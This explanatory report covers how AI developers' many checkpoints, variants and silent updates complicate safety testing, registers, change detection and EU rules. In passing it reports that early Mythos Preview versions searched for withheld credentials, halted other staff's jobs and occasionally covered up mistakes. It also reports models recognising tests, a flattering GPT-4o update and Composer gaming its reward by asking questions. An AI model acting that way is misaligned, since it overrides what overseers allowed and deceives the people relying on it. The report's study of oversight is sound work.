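# Which AI model is being tested when a developer trains and uses many versions at once

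## How one training run produces many models

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests for abilities that could do serious harm and for unwanted behaviour. The developer runs most of these tests, and outside bodies run some. The main round usually comes shortly before release, and the developer publishes the results under the model's name in a document that many companies call a system card. But a developer makes many versions of a model, uses many of them in-house and may keep changing the one it sells, so readers often cannot tell which version produced a test result.

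This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected partners because of its skill at attacking software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an AI agent must attack from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the first range, a 32-step network takeover that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed the second, "Cooling Tower". AISI identified the model only by name. AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for "a newer checkpoint" under the same name, which completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

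According to a later analysis by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), one Mythos Preview was an early internal checkpoint, and a much stronger one went to the partners on 7 April. So Anthropic's partners and staff already had a model that could complete Cooling Tower while the public result described one that could not. The mix-up also distorted comparisons with competitors. Some people argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which was true of the early version.

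The increase from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts is by itself weak evidence that the later version was stronger, since two equally able versions would differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The first completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, as is Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks. On that index, the early version is close to GPT-5.5, which is two to three months ahead of the trend, while the April version is about seven months ahead, with a margin of error of 3 to 13 months.

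### From base model to system

A language model is a long list of numbers called weights. The first and largest training run adjusts them until the model predicts text and other data well, producing the base model. Because that run is expensive, developers build on the same base model many times.

The later stages shape the base model for use. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) the order is typical: a round of "mid-training" to improve particular knowledge and skills, then supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, together with reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal favours some outputs over others. The developer saves the weights at various points along the way, and each save is a checkpoint. (Anthropic calls these saves "snapshots". The word is more useful in a narrower sense, for a version that the developer has frozen and given a fixed identifier.)

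Any version whose weights differ from another's is a variant. Checkpoints are variants, and further kinds branch off from them:

- A fine-tune is a checkpoint with extra training for some purpose, such as writing code in the company's own style.
- A helpful-only variant has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Testers use it to see what the model can do when refusals don't get in the way, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies also use such variants for ordinary research work.
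- A compressed copy stores the weights less precisely, or drops some of them, so that the model runs more cheaply.

All the variants that descend from one base model form a lineage. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, makes lineages harder to define, because the smaller model may have a base model of its own and still pick up much of the larger one's behaviour. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers state whether an internal model is related to a public one by fine-tuning or distillation, so that outsiders can infer what safety training it probably had.

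Weights do nothing until software runs them. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated turns, so that it can work through a long task instead of answering once. An agent is a model in a scaffold. A research agent, for example, might read a codebase, launch an experiment and use the result to decide what to try next. The system is the variant together with its scaffold, prompts, filters, permissions and computing budget.

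Two systems with identical weights can get different test results. In one of its test suites, AISI deliberately uses a simple scaffold and caps each task at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and it says this understates what models can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. With the cap removed and the weights unchanged, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

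Permissions matter as much as budget because they affect how much harm a mistake can do. A public chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, while an internal research system with the same weights may be able to edit experimental code and launch training runs. Kwon and Casper conclude that the two systems' risk profiles can differ substantially.

A product name can be an alias, meaning a name or identifier that can point to different snapshots over time and sometimes covers several models at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes "GPT-5" as a fast model, a slower reasoning model, a mini version of each for users who had reached their usage limits, and a router that chose among them. OpenAI kept training the router on live signals, such as users switching models by hand. A test of "GPT-5" could therefore be a test of any of these parts, or of the whole system as it was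 on a given day.

### Capability tests and behaviour tests

Safety tests are of two kinds. A capability test measures what a model can do when it has good tools and is trying to succeed. A behaviour test measures what it tends to do, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request or hides a mistake. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "dual-use capabilities" and "concerning propensities".

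A capability test measures the most a model can do. One success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester used a poor prompt or too small a budget. This is why Anthropic ran its automated tests of biological and chemical knowledge on several checkpoints of Mythos Preview and a helpful-only variant and reported the highest score, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains. AISI was similarly careful in interpreting the Cooling Tower result. The early version had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so the test didn't show how good it was at attacking industrial equipment.

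Behaviour tests measure how often a model behaves in a certain way, which depends on the situation. A model that behaves well in a short chat may not do so eight hours into a coding job. Rare behaviour is also hard to catch. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have at most a 1% chance of containing even one case. Testers can improve the odds by building situations that tempt the model to misbehave, but the model may then notice that it is being tested. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from the main behavioural test suite.

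Neither kind of test can replace the other. Anthropic found that all the versions of Mythos Preview it had used were less risky than the older Claude Opus 4.6 on every measure that isolated the model's inclinations. But some early versions did more alarming things in practice, mainly because they were more capable and staff gave them harder work.

### Four assumptions of testing at release

Testing a named model at its release makes sense if the model is fixed, it is the most capable one the developer has, risk begins at release, and changes come in distinct steps. Similar assumptions roughly hold for most consumer products. Kwon and Casper argue that AI regulation inherited many of these assumptions from product law, where development comes before deployment, harm comes from customers' use, and duties start when the product enters the market.

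A model is most likely to stay fixed when it is sold as a snapshot, because customers want stability. Anthropic and xAI both say that their results concern the final version unless they state otherwise. The exceptions tend to be the slowest tests and tests by outsiders. Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming for biological and chemical weapons (specialists trying to draw dangerous help out of the model) on a helpful-only variant from an earlier checkpoint, and relied on automated scores to argue that this variant was comparable to the final version. xAI gave outside testers an early snapshot of Grok 4.20. OpenAI's earlier o1 release raised the same issue. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a defender of the release who conceded that OpenAI had run its tests for severe risks on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. Models can also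 change after release. OpenAI warns in *GPT-5.5 Instant* that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores at launch.

In August 2026, Anthropic had a stronger model than the one it had released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and data generation. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that Model 2 led the released Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's general capability index, but scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. The second result seems more relevant to risks inside the company.

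A rule requiring tests only for releases would have missed Model 2. The public learned of it because Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which are tied to dates rather than products. Each report takes into account models and events up to a coverage date, which was 15 July for the August report. Earlier in the year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had taken a similar approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), testing the most capable internal models of four companies independently of any release.

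Internal deployment can create risk before a model is released. The term means the use of a model by the developer's own staff or automated processes, whether or not the developer ever releases it. Kwon and Casper count only systems that nobody outside the company can use, while Charnock and colleagues include public models that do privileged work inside it. The broader definition seems better for judging risk. Internal work includes writing code, running experiments and, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out, training, evaluating and monitoring other models.

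*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's own dates, 24 February and 7 April, to calculate that Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. The February model was an early version, which Anthropic tested for 24 hours before allowing agentic use. The tests found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. During the internal use that followed, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions. One version searched computer memory for credentials that staff had chosen not to give it. Another, when a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, also stopped similar jobs belonging to everyone else. The 24-hour check had not caught the most worrying behaviours, and Anthropic has said that it did not know how risky these versions were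 when it first deployed them. A test of the final model would have come after nearly all of these incidents.

The remaining assumption is that models change in distinct steps. Internal systems have no customers who need a stable version, so a company can keep fine-tuning them on its own data and connecting them to other systems. Kwon and Casper think such changes tend to come continuously. The weights still change in steps of a kind, because every checkpoint is a separate object that someone can store, count and test. But there are many steps, most of them small, and nothing about a checkpoint marks it as the one that matters. Prompts, tools and permissions can also change without producing a new checkpoint.

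### A developer with forty variants

Larkfield, a fictional developer, has one base model, and its staff and automated processes use 40 variants descended from it. Three variants power research agents, a fourth is used internally and also sold to the public, and the other 36 do everything else, from coding help to generating training data.

If Larkfield tests only the variant it releases, it tests one of 40 and none of the three that run its research. The share is even smaller if each combination of variant and scaffold counts as a separate system, since three scaffolds per variant would make 120 systems. However, fully assessing all 40 variants would be slow and probably wasteful, because many of them may differ very little.

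Anyone assessing Larkfield has to choose a unit of assessment, the thing a test result or safety judgement applies to. It could be a single variant, a system, the whole lineage or the company. The assessor could then test one variant fully and use it as a reference model for comparison with later variants. To extend the results to a compressed copy, for example, Larkfield would need a carry-over argument, a reasoned case that results from one variant still hold for another. Such arguments become weaker as the variants diverge, so the assessor also needs triggers, which are conditions set in advance that require a new assessment. All of this depends on a chain of custody, the records that let someone confirm that the system Larkfield's staff are using today is the one the testers examined.

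## Keeping a register of versions and updates

Somebody has to compile a register that lists Larkfield's 40 variants and the systems staff have built around each one before an assessor can decide which variants to test. The assessor will need the register again after the tests to establish the chain of custody.

### What each entry records

Each entry should describe a whole system, not only its weights. It starts with an identifier. A plain name works if nobody ever reuses it, but a content hash is safer. Software computes this short string from a file, and changing even one number in the weights produces a different string. The entry then names the parent variant and describes the training that produced this one from it, which helps the assessor judge whether the parent's test results might still hold. It also lists the scaffold, permissions and users, which show what the system can reach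 and who directs it. It records the dates of use so that an investigator can trace an incident to the system that caused it. The last field lists the tests that apply, including any that Larkfield ran on a different variant.

Three of Larkfield's entries might look like this:

| Identifier and weights hash | Parent | Training change | Scaffold | Permissions | Users | In use | Tests that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
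| LK-04 chat, 7c1e… | Base model | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for general use | Chat app with safety filter | Web search | Public | From 3 Sept 2026 | Full release round, finished 28 Aug |
| LK-04 coder, 7c1e… | Base model | Same weights as LK-04 chat | Coding agent | Edit company code | 300 staff | From 20 July 2026 | Capability results from the release round; no behaviour tests in this scaffold |
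| LK-11 researcher, e05b… | LK-04 | Reinforcement learning on Larkfield's own experiments | Research agent | Edit experiments, launch training runs | 25 researchers, automated jobs | From 14 Sept 2026 | 24-hour behaviour check only |

The chat product and the coding agent have the same hash, so a register with one line per set of weights would merge them. It would also hide that staff used LK-04 for more than five weeks before Larkfield finished the release tests. The research agent has the widest permissions and the least testing, and its hash shows that Larkfield ran the release tests on a different model.

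A model's parent can come from another company. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 models on the same open checkpoint, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor would depend on Moonshot for the record of everything that happened before that checkpoint.

Staff can also forget to enter a variant. Larkfield could reduce that risk by having its launch software block any weights file without an entry, and the assessor could compare the register with the logs of the company's computing jobs. Larkfield should also keep the weights of retired variants for some time, because nobody can rerun a test on a deleted file, even with its hash.

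### Weights, surrounding system and product surface

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that companies make after release into three layers. Changes at the model layer alter the weights, through further training, distillation or compression. Changes at the system layer alter only what surrounds the weights, such as the safety filters, tools, routing, computing budget or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The surface layer is the product through which people reach the model, such as a chatbot or an API (the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model). Two surfaces can differ at the same moment under the same model name, and a chatbot can switch models mid-session.

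A hash of the weights detects only changes at the model layer, but companies have reported recent problems involving changes at every layer, sometimes in combination.

For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout in ChatGPT began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to two sets of weights and at least three combinations of weights and system prompt.

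This update was unusually bad, but OpenAI updated the model routinely and had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each, staff typically tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into one model. The changes in the April version included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A register should therefore list every change in an update and state whether the tests covered the combined model.

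OpenAI did test the mixture, and the standard evaluations looked good. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It did not announce the update prominently and admits that its release notes gave too little information, so a better register could have helped outsiders to date the change, though it would not have prevented the mistake.

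Cursor changes its weights far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of reinforcement learning on live use. Cursor serves a checkpoint to its users, collects billions of tokens from their interactions, turns their reactions into reward signals and adjusts all the weights. It then runs its test suites and deploys the new checkpoint if it finds no significant regression. Cursor can ship a new checkpoint "as often as every five hours". Daily Dose of DS, a data science teaching site, dates the account to March 2026 and gives the same interval. At full pace that would be 33 checkpoints a week, too many to register by hand, so the deployment software would have to write the entries.

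Training on live use can also push behaviour steadily in one direction. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Comparing each checkpoint only with its parent might miss a gradual decline. If every checkpoint made 0.5% fewer edits than its parent, edits would fall by about 15% over 33 checkpoints. It would help to also record a comparison with a fixed earlier snapshot.

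Behaviour can change even when nobody trains anything. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the infrastructure that runs Anthropic's models made their answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation:

- A routing error related to the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
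- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the Sonnet 4 faults from 5 August to 4 September. Anyone who tested Sonnet 4 through the API in that period could have received normal or degraded answers, depending on where each request went. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company says its own evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

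A register that listed only model weights would have shown nothing unusual that month. To be useful, it would also have to record the serving software, the hardware and the share of requests that each configuration handled. Anthropic uses three kinds of chips, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, so one snapshot can need at least three entries.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had a different problem, which affected only some of its products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a month of complaints to three changes that affected the coding agent Claude Code and two related products. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. On 16 April it added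 an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. It had reversed all three changes by 20 April. Customers who called the same models directly through the API were unaffected.

Anthropic had tested the length instruction for several weeks without finding a regression. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. The company also promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code instead of the version for testing new features. If Larkfield's staff used a special build of its coding agent, their good experience would be weak evidence about the customers' build, so the register should list the two builds separately.

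### What outsiders can confirm

Even if a company keeps a complete internal register, customers and regulators may have to take its word that it serves the system it tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined how far outsiders can check this using public documents and ordinary API access. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which serve models from several developers (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

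Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about version names, change logs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Four more questions apply only to hosts. One person assigned all the scores, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each one. The evidence has more than 270 entries, some from archived copies of web pages up to a year old. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

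The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. The percentage is slightly too low, because two of the nine had no comparable chatbot and could earn at most 35 points. If each developer is scored as a percentage of the points it could earn, the average is 45% and Cohere ranks just ahead of OpenAI.

The companies did much better at publishing safety results than at connecting them to a particular snapshot:

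| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented identifier that customers can fix in place | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| A change log that flags safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| The fixed snapshot behind the published evaluation | 1 of 9, in part |
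| A way to confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Eight of the nine keep a public change log, but these logs mostly cover launches and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in the behaviour of an existing version.

The researchers looked for a chain of custody by asking whether each company's latest safety document named a unique identifier for the tested model, whether customers could still call the model by that identifier, and whether outsiders had enough detail to repeat the tests. They found no complete chain at any company. Anthropic came closest. It documents fixed identifiers for recent models, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the evaluations used the final snapshot, although some reported scores are the highest across several internal snapshots.

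OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers can call a dated snapshot, "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not link that snapshot to either name, so an auditor cannot tell which snapshot produced the scores.

Even if an evaluation report named the snapshot tested, nobody outside the company could check that the API was serving the same weights, system prompt and filters. An API can return a model name with every answer, but the company chooses that name.

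One model name can refer to many versions over time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered customers a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and over nineteen months the model behind that name changed across ten documented releases. Two names can also refer to the same model, as happened when DeepSeek upgraded both "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-coder" to V2.5. DeepSeek published notes on these releases, so customers who read them could follow the changes, but a test result labelled "deepseek-chat" with no date could belong to any of ten models.

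Replicate had the best identifiers in the sample. It labels each version of a hosted model with a content hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can call the same version later, and Abraham and Bucknall conclude that this lets the evaluator verify an exact match. That seems a little strong, since the evaluator still relies on Replicate to run the file that the hash describes. But the hash does rule out the ordinary case in which a name is reassigned to a new model without notice, and Replicate's example shows that a commercial service can offer fixed identifiers.

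Companies that host a model also create versions of it. By default, Azure applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format that it discloses, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September. The "in use" field of a register therefore needs a separate date for each company that hosts the model.

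Outsiders who want to run their own checks may also face contractual limits. Six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere prohibits it explicitly, while the other five have broader rules against using their services to build competing products. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a rule in July 2025, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among its concerns.

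All these scores measure public disclosure and don't cover internal registers. Larkfield could keep an excellent register, show it to a regulator in confidence and still score zero on whether outsiders can confirm what it serves. The study also covers only models that customers can call, so even a perfect score would provide no information about Larkfield's research agents. The paper proposes two remedies: a set of triggers for disclosure and retesting, and legal protection for good-faith benchmarking. These also apply mainly to hosted APIs.

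### Detecting unannounced changes

Outsiders can look for unannounced changes to a model by comparing its outputs at two times. They have to compare many answers from each time, because language models choose words partly at random and an unchanged model will often answer the same question differently.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) do this in *Model Equality Testing* with a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two sets of data come from the same source. In their main simulations, they sent 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia text, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each version. They counted how often two answers to the same prompt had the same token in the same position. If the versions are identical, answers from different versions should match about as often as answers from the same version.

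The distance between the versions is the match rate within the first set, plus the match rate within the second, minus twice the match rate between them. If answers match in 20% of positions within each set and in 17% between the sets, the distance is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.17 = 0.06. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 0.06 or more, the tester concludes that the versions differ.

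The test caught a real change about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%) across several kinds of compression and watermarking (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as AI-generated). It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from the effect on the Wikipedia task. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied a stricter version of the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) for Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights that Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One Llama model at Perplexity deviated about as much as a different model would have.

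The comparison needs a trustworthy starting point. For Llama, that was Meta's public weights. For a closed model, it has to be a set of earlier answers, so anyone who tests such a model should save a few hundred of its ordinary answers on the day of the test and file them with the register entry.

The method was weak at detecting 16-bit weights in place of 32-bit ones, a mild form of compression. Others have had less success with it overall. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that it detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually near 5%, which is about how often a test at the usual threshold would flag an unchanged model. The paper also found that the same model could look quite different when run on different software. The results may differ because the models and compression methods did, but they suggest that failing to detect a change is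 weak evidence that there was none.

Faults that affect only some requests are especially hard to find this way. The test uses a squared distance, so a fault that affects 16% of requests, as one of Anthropic's did in its worst hour, produces only 0.16², or about 2.6%, of the expected distance it would produce if it affected every request. A dishonest company could exploit this by substituting a cheaper model only some of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers that case. Its test ranks the API's output against output from a reference model the tester runs locally, and the ranks should spread evenly if the two models are the same. For a closed model, only the developer or an assessor with access to the weights could run the reference.

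Both tests check whether outputs are statistically consistent with the reference. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with checks that use a shared sampling seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. A tester with the seed and the weights could rerun a specific request and compare the two answers directly. This check is stronger but needs the company's cooperation.

A cheaper approach uses the probabilities that some APIs return for the leading candidates for each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logarithms of these probabilities. These values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers average them over repeated requests in each of two periods and test whether the averages differ.

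They compared the methods on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models. They scored each method on how well it separated changed from unchanged models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Their method scored 0.915, and Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 with their method and $146 with Gao and colleagues' test.

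Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37, 34 were in models with public weights, which customers might have expected to stay the same. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply, so the true number of model changes is unknown.

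The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, a much smaller change than would normally justify a new safety assessment, and it cannot distinguish a new model from new serving software. An alert is therefore mainly a reason to check the register or ask the company. The method is less sensitive to LoRA, a popular and cheap form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights. It works only where the API returns probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints did on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs. A company could also recognise the monitoring request and send it to the old model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims for similarly low costs for ordinary API users, who must repeat the detection step for as long as they want to monitor the model.

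Knowing which decisions have changed between versions is more useful to a safety assessor than knowing the size of a statistical difference. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a simple measure of these changes. The tester keeps a fixed set of requests, sorts each version's responses by outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person, and calculates the share of requests whose outcome differs between the versions.

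Suppose Larkfield keeps 400 such requests. The old version of its chat product answers 300, refuses 80 and passes 20 to a person. The new version produces the same totals, so its refusal rate is still 20%. But 12 requests that the old version refused now get an answer, and 12 that it answered now get a refusal. The outcome differs for 24 of the 400 requests, a drift of 6%. The refusal rate alone would not show this change. The assessor can now read the 12 newly answered requests to see whether any are dangerous.

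Some of the 6% may be due to chance. If a version refuses a certain request nine times out of ten, two runs of that version will disagree on it 18% of the time. Larkfield should therefore run the old version twice and count the requests on which the two runs disagree. If they disagree on 8 requests, or 2%, the update probably explains most of the drift but not all.

A drift of zero would not prove that the versions behave alike. Even if the 400 requests were a random sample of real use, Larkfield could miss a change affecting up to about 0.75% of requests. It would also miss any change limited to kinds of request it had not included. The measure would not detect changes within a type of outcome either. GPT-4o presumably answered most ordinary requests both before and after the April 2025 update, so its drift could have been close to zero while its answers became much more flattering. Abbas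 and colleagues recommend scoring the correctness of the answers as well, but a flattering answer can be correct, so Larkfield would need a separate test for flattery.

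## Choosing what the assessment applies to

Larkfield finished its release tests on 28 August with results for one file of weights, LK-04. It could present them as evidence about that file, everything it builds on the same base model, the chat product, the use of the coding agent by 300 staff, or how well Larkfield controls its AI in general. The tests support some of these claims much better than others, so the assessor has to choose a unit of assessment before interpreting the results or ordering more tests.

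### Five units compared

The counts in the last column assume that each of Larkfield's 40 variants runs in three scaffolds, with two sets of permissions in each scaffold, such as one that lets the system read company code and one that lets it change that code.

| Unit | What a good result claims | Risks it suits | Assessments at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | These weights lack a dangerous ability, or rarely show a harmful tendency, under the test conditions | Theft or open release of the weights | 40 |
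| Lineage | Nothing that Larkfield builds on this base model will exceed a stated level of risk | Abilities that come mainly from the first training run | 1 |
| System | These weights, with these filters, prompts and tools, resist misuse | Misuse by customers | 120 |
| Deployment | This system is safe enough for these users, this work and these permissions | Sabotage and accidents inside the company | 240 |
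| Developer | Larkfield keeps the total risk from all its models acceptably low | Weak security, poor monitoring, risks that add up across models | 1 |

If a team needs one week for a full round of tests, it needs 40 weeks to test 40 snapshots, more than two years for 120 systems and more than four and a half years for 240 deployments. Larkfield would have retired most of its variants by then.

Assessing a single lineage or a single developer may still take a lot of work. A claim about the lineage covers every variant, including those Larkfield hasn't made yet. One variant that can help design a pathogen is enough to show that the lineage has the ability, but finding 39 variants that can't doesn't show that the fortieth can't. The assessor would have to test the strongest variants hard and leave a margin for later training. Assessing a developer means reading logs, checking security and interviewing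 staff, which takes time and needs access that companies may not want to give.

A snapshot result is the most precise of the five because anyone with the same file can repeat the test, but it also goes out of date fastest. If Larkfield trained one variant on live use at Cursor's top speed, that variant alone would produce 33 snapshots a week. A result also depends on more than the weights. For example, GPT-5.5 reliably solved an extra task when AISI removed the cap on tokens.

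Testing a whole system covers its prompts and filters, but any edit to them can undermine the result. An assessment of a deployment also includes permissions and users, which can change while the system stays the same, so it comes closest to the way harm would happen. But deployments affect each other, and assessing each one separately can miss this. Suppose LK-11 writes experiments and another Larkfield variant reviews its code. Each may pass its own assessment, yet both may overlook the same flaw because they learned from the same data.

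A developer assessment can look for such shared weaknesses. But a favourable judgement about a whole company can hide one dangerous variant, and it is hard to check because nobody can rerun it like a test on a model file.

An assessor will probably need more than one unit of assessment. To learn whether a thief could use stolen weights to plan an attack, the assessor should test a helpful-only snapshot with good tools. To learn whether a research agent might sabotage a training run, the assessor needs to study the deployment, including who reviews the agent's work. Laws and company policies also mix units, sometimes without making that clear.

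### The EU's broad definition of a model

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide "general-purpose" AI models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. To apply these rules, the European Commission has to decide which versions count as the same model.

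Paragraph 23 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, starts a model's lifecycle at the beginning of the large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities. The Commission chose this starting point because companies develop models through repeated and connected steps, such as distillation, compression and merging weights, which make it difficult to draw a clear boundary. Anything the provider later develops from that run "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". This applies before and after release, and when someone else does the work on the provider's behalf.

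Among the five units, this rule uses lineage, so Larkfield has one model under it. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), reads the rule to mean that a provider's own later work never creates a new model. The preliminary guidelines of April 2025 had also addressed when an original provider's modification would create one, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

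The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

#### The one-third test for outsiders

A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change.

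Suppose Larkfield used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its model. An outside company that uses 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it passes the threshold of 2 × 10²⁵, becomes a provider and must notify the Commission. If Larkfield uses the same amount to turn LK-04 into a research agent, it still has one model. This would be true even if the extra training used more compute than the original run.

If an outsider doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original developer used, the Commission instead uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission also considers who controls the weights, so when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the developer may still count as the one who modified it.

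The Commission made the threshold relative because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. Training on the same extra data takes about ten times as much compute for a model ten times larger, so an absolute threshold would have covered small changes to large models.

Identical training produces a new provider's model when an outsider does it, but the same old model when Larkfield does it. This difference makes more sense if the two rules are meant to settle who is responsible. Larkfield already has duties for its whole lineage, so calling LK-11 a new model would add little, whereas an outsider has no duties until a rule assigns them. The Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large outside modification will change the systemic risk.

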